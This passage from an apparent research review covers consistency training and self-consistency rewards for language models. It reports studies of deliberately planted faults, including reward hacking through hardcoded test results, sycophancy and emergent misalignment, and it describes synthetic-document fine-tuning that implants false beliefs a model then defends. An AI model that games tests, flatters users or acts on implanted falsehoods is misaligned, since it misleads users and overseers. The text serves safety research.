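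Probes could help fill this gap, but they can also be sensitive to wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a probe for honesty. The probe scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who used such a probe to compare a model before and after consistency training could mistake the probe's sensitivity to wording for a fragmented belief in the model.

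## Experiments in which the consistent answer is false or unwanted

Consistency training copies answers from one prompt or sample to others, so its effect should depend on how good the copied answers are. Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by giving open models a known fault and then training them for consistency. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Africa and Mani planted four faults:

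- *Reward hacking* is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- The *spurious correlation* linked the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews to high ratings.
- For *sycophancy*, the models trained on about 20 problems in which a user gave the right greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. On average, the models then also confirmed 78% of users' wrong answers.

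Five of the seven training methods fine-tune a model on its own selected or revised responses. One keeps the response the model finds most probable, one keeps the response that a separate ranking model prefers, and one keeps answers that agree across formats. Another has the model improve its own draft, and the last has it score its own response. Of these, only the method that checks formats compares answers to different prompts. The remaining two methods are BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani completed 602 runs on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how much each fault changed with BCT and ACT, in percentage points, and how many of 20 runs reduced it:

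| Planted fault | ACT | Runs reduced | BCT | Runs reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

BCT and ACT both sharply reduced the first two faults but made sycophancy more common, although the rise after BCT was not statistically significant. The other five methods reduced sycophancy in only 34 of 134 runs (25%). They reduced reward hacking in 72 of 135 runs (53%), so the strong overall result against reward hacking comes mainly from BCT and ACT. In both counts, the remaining runs include any that left the fault unchanged, so they did not necessarily all make it worse.

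BCT and ACT may also have damaged the models. Average MMLU scores were 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Some of the fall in reward hacking may therefore reflect a loss of general ability.

### Whether selection explains the effect

Africa and Mani prove when choosing among a model's responses makes a fault more common. Let *S* be the score that a method gives a response, and let *M* be 1 if the response has the fault and 0 if it does not. The chance of the fault at a given score is

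η(*s*) = P( *M* = 1 | *S* = *s* ).

The method samples *k* responses independently and keeps the one with the highest score, *Y*\*. If η(*s*) never falls as the score rises, then

P( *M*(*Y*\*) = 1 ) ≥ P( *M*(*Y*) = 1 ),

where *Y* is a single random response. The left side also never falls as *k* increases. If η(*s*) never rises with the score, both results reverse and selection makes the fault less common or leaves it unchanged.

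Suppose half of a model's responses score high and half score low, and 70% of the high-scoring ones are sycophantic, compared with 30% of the low-scoring ones. A single response is then sycophantic half the time. If the model writes three responses, at least one scores high 87.5% of the time. If a high-scoring response is selected whenever there is one, the selected response is sycophantic 65% of the time. With more responses to choose from, this rate approaches 70%.

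In the experiments, however, scores were usually only weakly related to the fault. When Africa and Mani divided responses into ten groups by score, the rate of the fault mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. In a test of three methods on reward hacking, all three reduced the fault more when there was only one candidate response, and so no selection, than when there were 16. Selection by score therefore does not explain most of the effects. Africa and Mani think the main cause is that the new training responses, as a group, differ from what the model would normally write.

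A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single response to each prompt, produced by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7 points, whereas the five methods that select or revise responses raised sycophancy by about 4 points on average. Fine-tuning on a model's own responses may be enough to weaken some faults, and selecting or revising those responses may add sycophancy. The evidence that selection or revision adds sycophancy is weaker, because only 30% of the control runs reduced sycophancy, close to the 25% for the other methods, and only the method that checks formats was significantly worse than the control in a direct comparison.

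Nearly all of that 4-point average rise also seems to come from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only to predict text. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to behave as an assistant, sycophancy changed by −0.2 points. The average covers five models, so the other three must have changed by less than 1 point on average.

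Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy in ordinary Gemma and Gemini models. Africa and Mani argue that this is compatible with their own result, because an ordinary model usually gives a sound answer to the clean prompt, and training copies that answer. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. This may not fully explain the results for BCT and ACT, because the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. The damage to the models' general abilities may also have contributed.

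Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency weakens faults that vary from one response to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large Llama model answered the same prompts, their responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This compares two models, so it does not measure how stable either fault is within one model. The results also changed with model size. On the two 70-billion-parameter models, all ten runs reduced emergent misalignment, but none reduced reward hacking, which rose by 23 points on average.

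### Rewarding the majority answer

The closest evidence on factual errors comes from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. This method is related to consistency training as defined here, but it compares several responses to one prompt rather than answers to different framings. It still shows what can happen when prolonged training rewards agreement and no one checks the answers.

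Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem. Each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. At first, the model improved about as quickly as one rewarded for correct answers, and on two of three training sets it reached about the same peak accuracy. On the third, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

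In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 steps.

He and colleagues also show why errors become entrenched. Let *p* be the probability of the most common answer, and let β set the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. A full update changes *p* to

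*p* e^(1/β) / ( *p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p* ).

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right answer 0.3, with the rest spread over other answers. If β is 1, three updates raise the wrong answer's probability to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93, while the right answer's falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the most common and its probability keeps rising. When they trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence, its top answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 3 cases. In the other 22, training made the model's initial answer more probable.

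Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show that when two answers start with similar probabilities, a few early samples can by chance put either one ahead, after which the reward widens the gap. They counted a multiple-choice question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that in longer training, majority rewards remained stable only for a mathematics-specialized model training on mathematics.

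### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), however, argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong majority answers are less harmful because a model trains on many questions at once. All questions share the same weights, so at usual batch sizes a question's own answer accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. If wrong answers push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the changes that correct answers have in common add up. In five models, training on majority answers pushed the weights in the same average direction as training on correct ones.

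The kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average direction stayed the same. When they reversed the same share according to response length, the average direction's cosine similarity to the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29. Sycophancy resembles the second case because a single rule, agreeing with the user, produces errors on many questions. This might help explain why sycophancy was harder to remove than reward hacking in most of Africa and Mani's experiments.

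Majority-vote training can even correct answers that start out wrong. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hard problems that Wilson and colleagues had held out. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples alone would explain. Training on correct labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of the most common answer on the full mathematics test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes. A later collapse also remains possible, because the 20 steps covered only about 5,000 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions and when training repeats the same prompts many times.

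*Co-rewarding* used a model's answers to each of two wordings of a problem to supervise its training on the other. Voting accuracy stayed stable on both wordings, whereas it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. But if a model makes the same mistake on both wordings, this method will train it towards the wrong answer on each.

### False facts that hold across contexts

A model may repeat a falsehood without using it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B to test how deeply a model can come to believe a falsehood. They chose what the model should believe, so this is not consistency training, but their tests are similar to those for integration.

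For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this *synthetic document fine-tuning* with persuasive prompts and with a method that edits weights directly.

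One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models used it, Slocum and colleagues asked them for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents or given the persuasive prompts often relied on the false temperature in tasks like these, while the directly edited models mostly did not.

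Slocum and colleagues next tested whether the models would keep the false facts when challenged. They warned the model that it had been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the fine-tuned models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Using probes, they also found that most facts implanted by fine-tuning had internal representations similar to those of true statements, unlike facts given in a prompt.

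Fine-tuning worked much better when the false claim was plausible. It worked well for invented recent events, such as a golfer's decision not to join a new league, and for most subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is a fragmented belief, and consistency training could resolve it either way. Training the model to match its answers from the criticism task would restore the inverse square law, while training it to match its answers to the physics problems would make it reject the truth more consistently.

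Models fine-tuned on many kinds of document applied the false fact to related tasks better than models fine-tuned on paraphrases of the original description. Showing how a claim is used may therefore integrate it better than rewording it, and this probably applies to true claims too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that matched whatever facts their prompt listed. This training made them hold the facts more firmly than prompting alone did, but the models gave them up more easily under pressure than facts implanted by ordinary synthetic documents.

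### When agreement recovers the truth

There is also evidence that a search for agreement can recover correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* looks for labels that are *mutually predictable*, which means that a model can predict each one from the labels of other questions. The version designed for large datasets works as follows:

1. The model labels every example, and the algorithm resolves contradictions between related labels.
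2. The algorithm divides the examples into groups, keeping logically related ones together.
3. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels this one. The algorithm again resolves any contradictions.
4. The model trains on the combined labels, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

If a model wrongly accepts one claim but most of its other labels are correct, a copy trained on those other labels may correct the error. This kind of agreement is broader than giving the same answer to paraphrases of a question, because it connects different questions. On several tasks, the method performed as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

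The search for coherence fails when the wanted distinction is not already prominent in the model, as in the experiment where the preferred poems were the ones that mention the sun. It can also fail when the errors are systematic, because labels based on a popular belief or a character's opinions may predict each other just as well as true labels do. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes the overall process as semi-supervised, because the search uses no labels but the model has already learned from a large body of text.

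### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to check the target answers before training. Africa and Mani recommend treating stable faults such as sycophancy first, through supervised training or human feedback. For factual questions, developers can drop or correct wrong clean answers, but this requires labels. When Gupta and colleagues did this for BCT, Gemma still became less likely to follow correct suggestions.

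Problems can be filtered by agreement without knowing the correct answers. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities, training remained stable for much longer, and performance was comparable to training on all the problems with correct answers. They also took the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model to keep the targets from drifting, which made training more stable without reducing performance much. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, moved the trained model much less in the direction that correct labels would have.

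A few verified answers can serve as anchors. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their problems, about 170, and used the correct answers only to decide when to stop training. This let them stop near peak performance, before the collapse. *TraPO* (2025) uses labelled examples throughout training to correct the model's own signal and to identify reliable unlabelled examples. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects questions for people to label and combines their answers with pseudo-labels for the rest. Verified answers help most if they cover questions the model gets confidently wrong, which are hard to find by looking only for disagreement.

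Another option is to withhold the reward when the model has no clear answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only if it is far ahead of the others. Weak majorities are especially risky in a common form of reinforcement learning that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If a share *f* of the responses gives the majority answer, each of them receives a training signal of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). This is 0.58 when 12 of 16 responses agree and 1.73 when only 4 do, so the least reliable answers are reinforced most strongly. Withholding the reward prevents this but does not protect against misconceptions the model holds confidently.

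*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors how unstable each problem's majority answer is during training. The instability peaks and then disappears as a consensus forms. This happens before accuracy visibly falls, so tracking it can show when to intervene while a correct minority answer survives. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to answers that pass a check by an outside tool. It finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so such checks are most useful on hard problems.

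Whatever safeguards are used, Africa and Mani advise testing for harmful behaviour both before and after consistency training, especially when the size of the model changes. In their experiments, the average score for compliance with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. An appendix describes higher scores as safer, but the main text and the results caption describe them as more harmful. Consistency training could therefore reduce the fault it targets while making another one worse.

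For factual beliefs, the tests developed by Slocum and colleagues could show whether a model relies on a falsehood in other tasks. An audit also has to compare the model's answers with an outside source, because models kept the most firmly implanted falsehoods even when asked to reconsider their answers.
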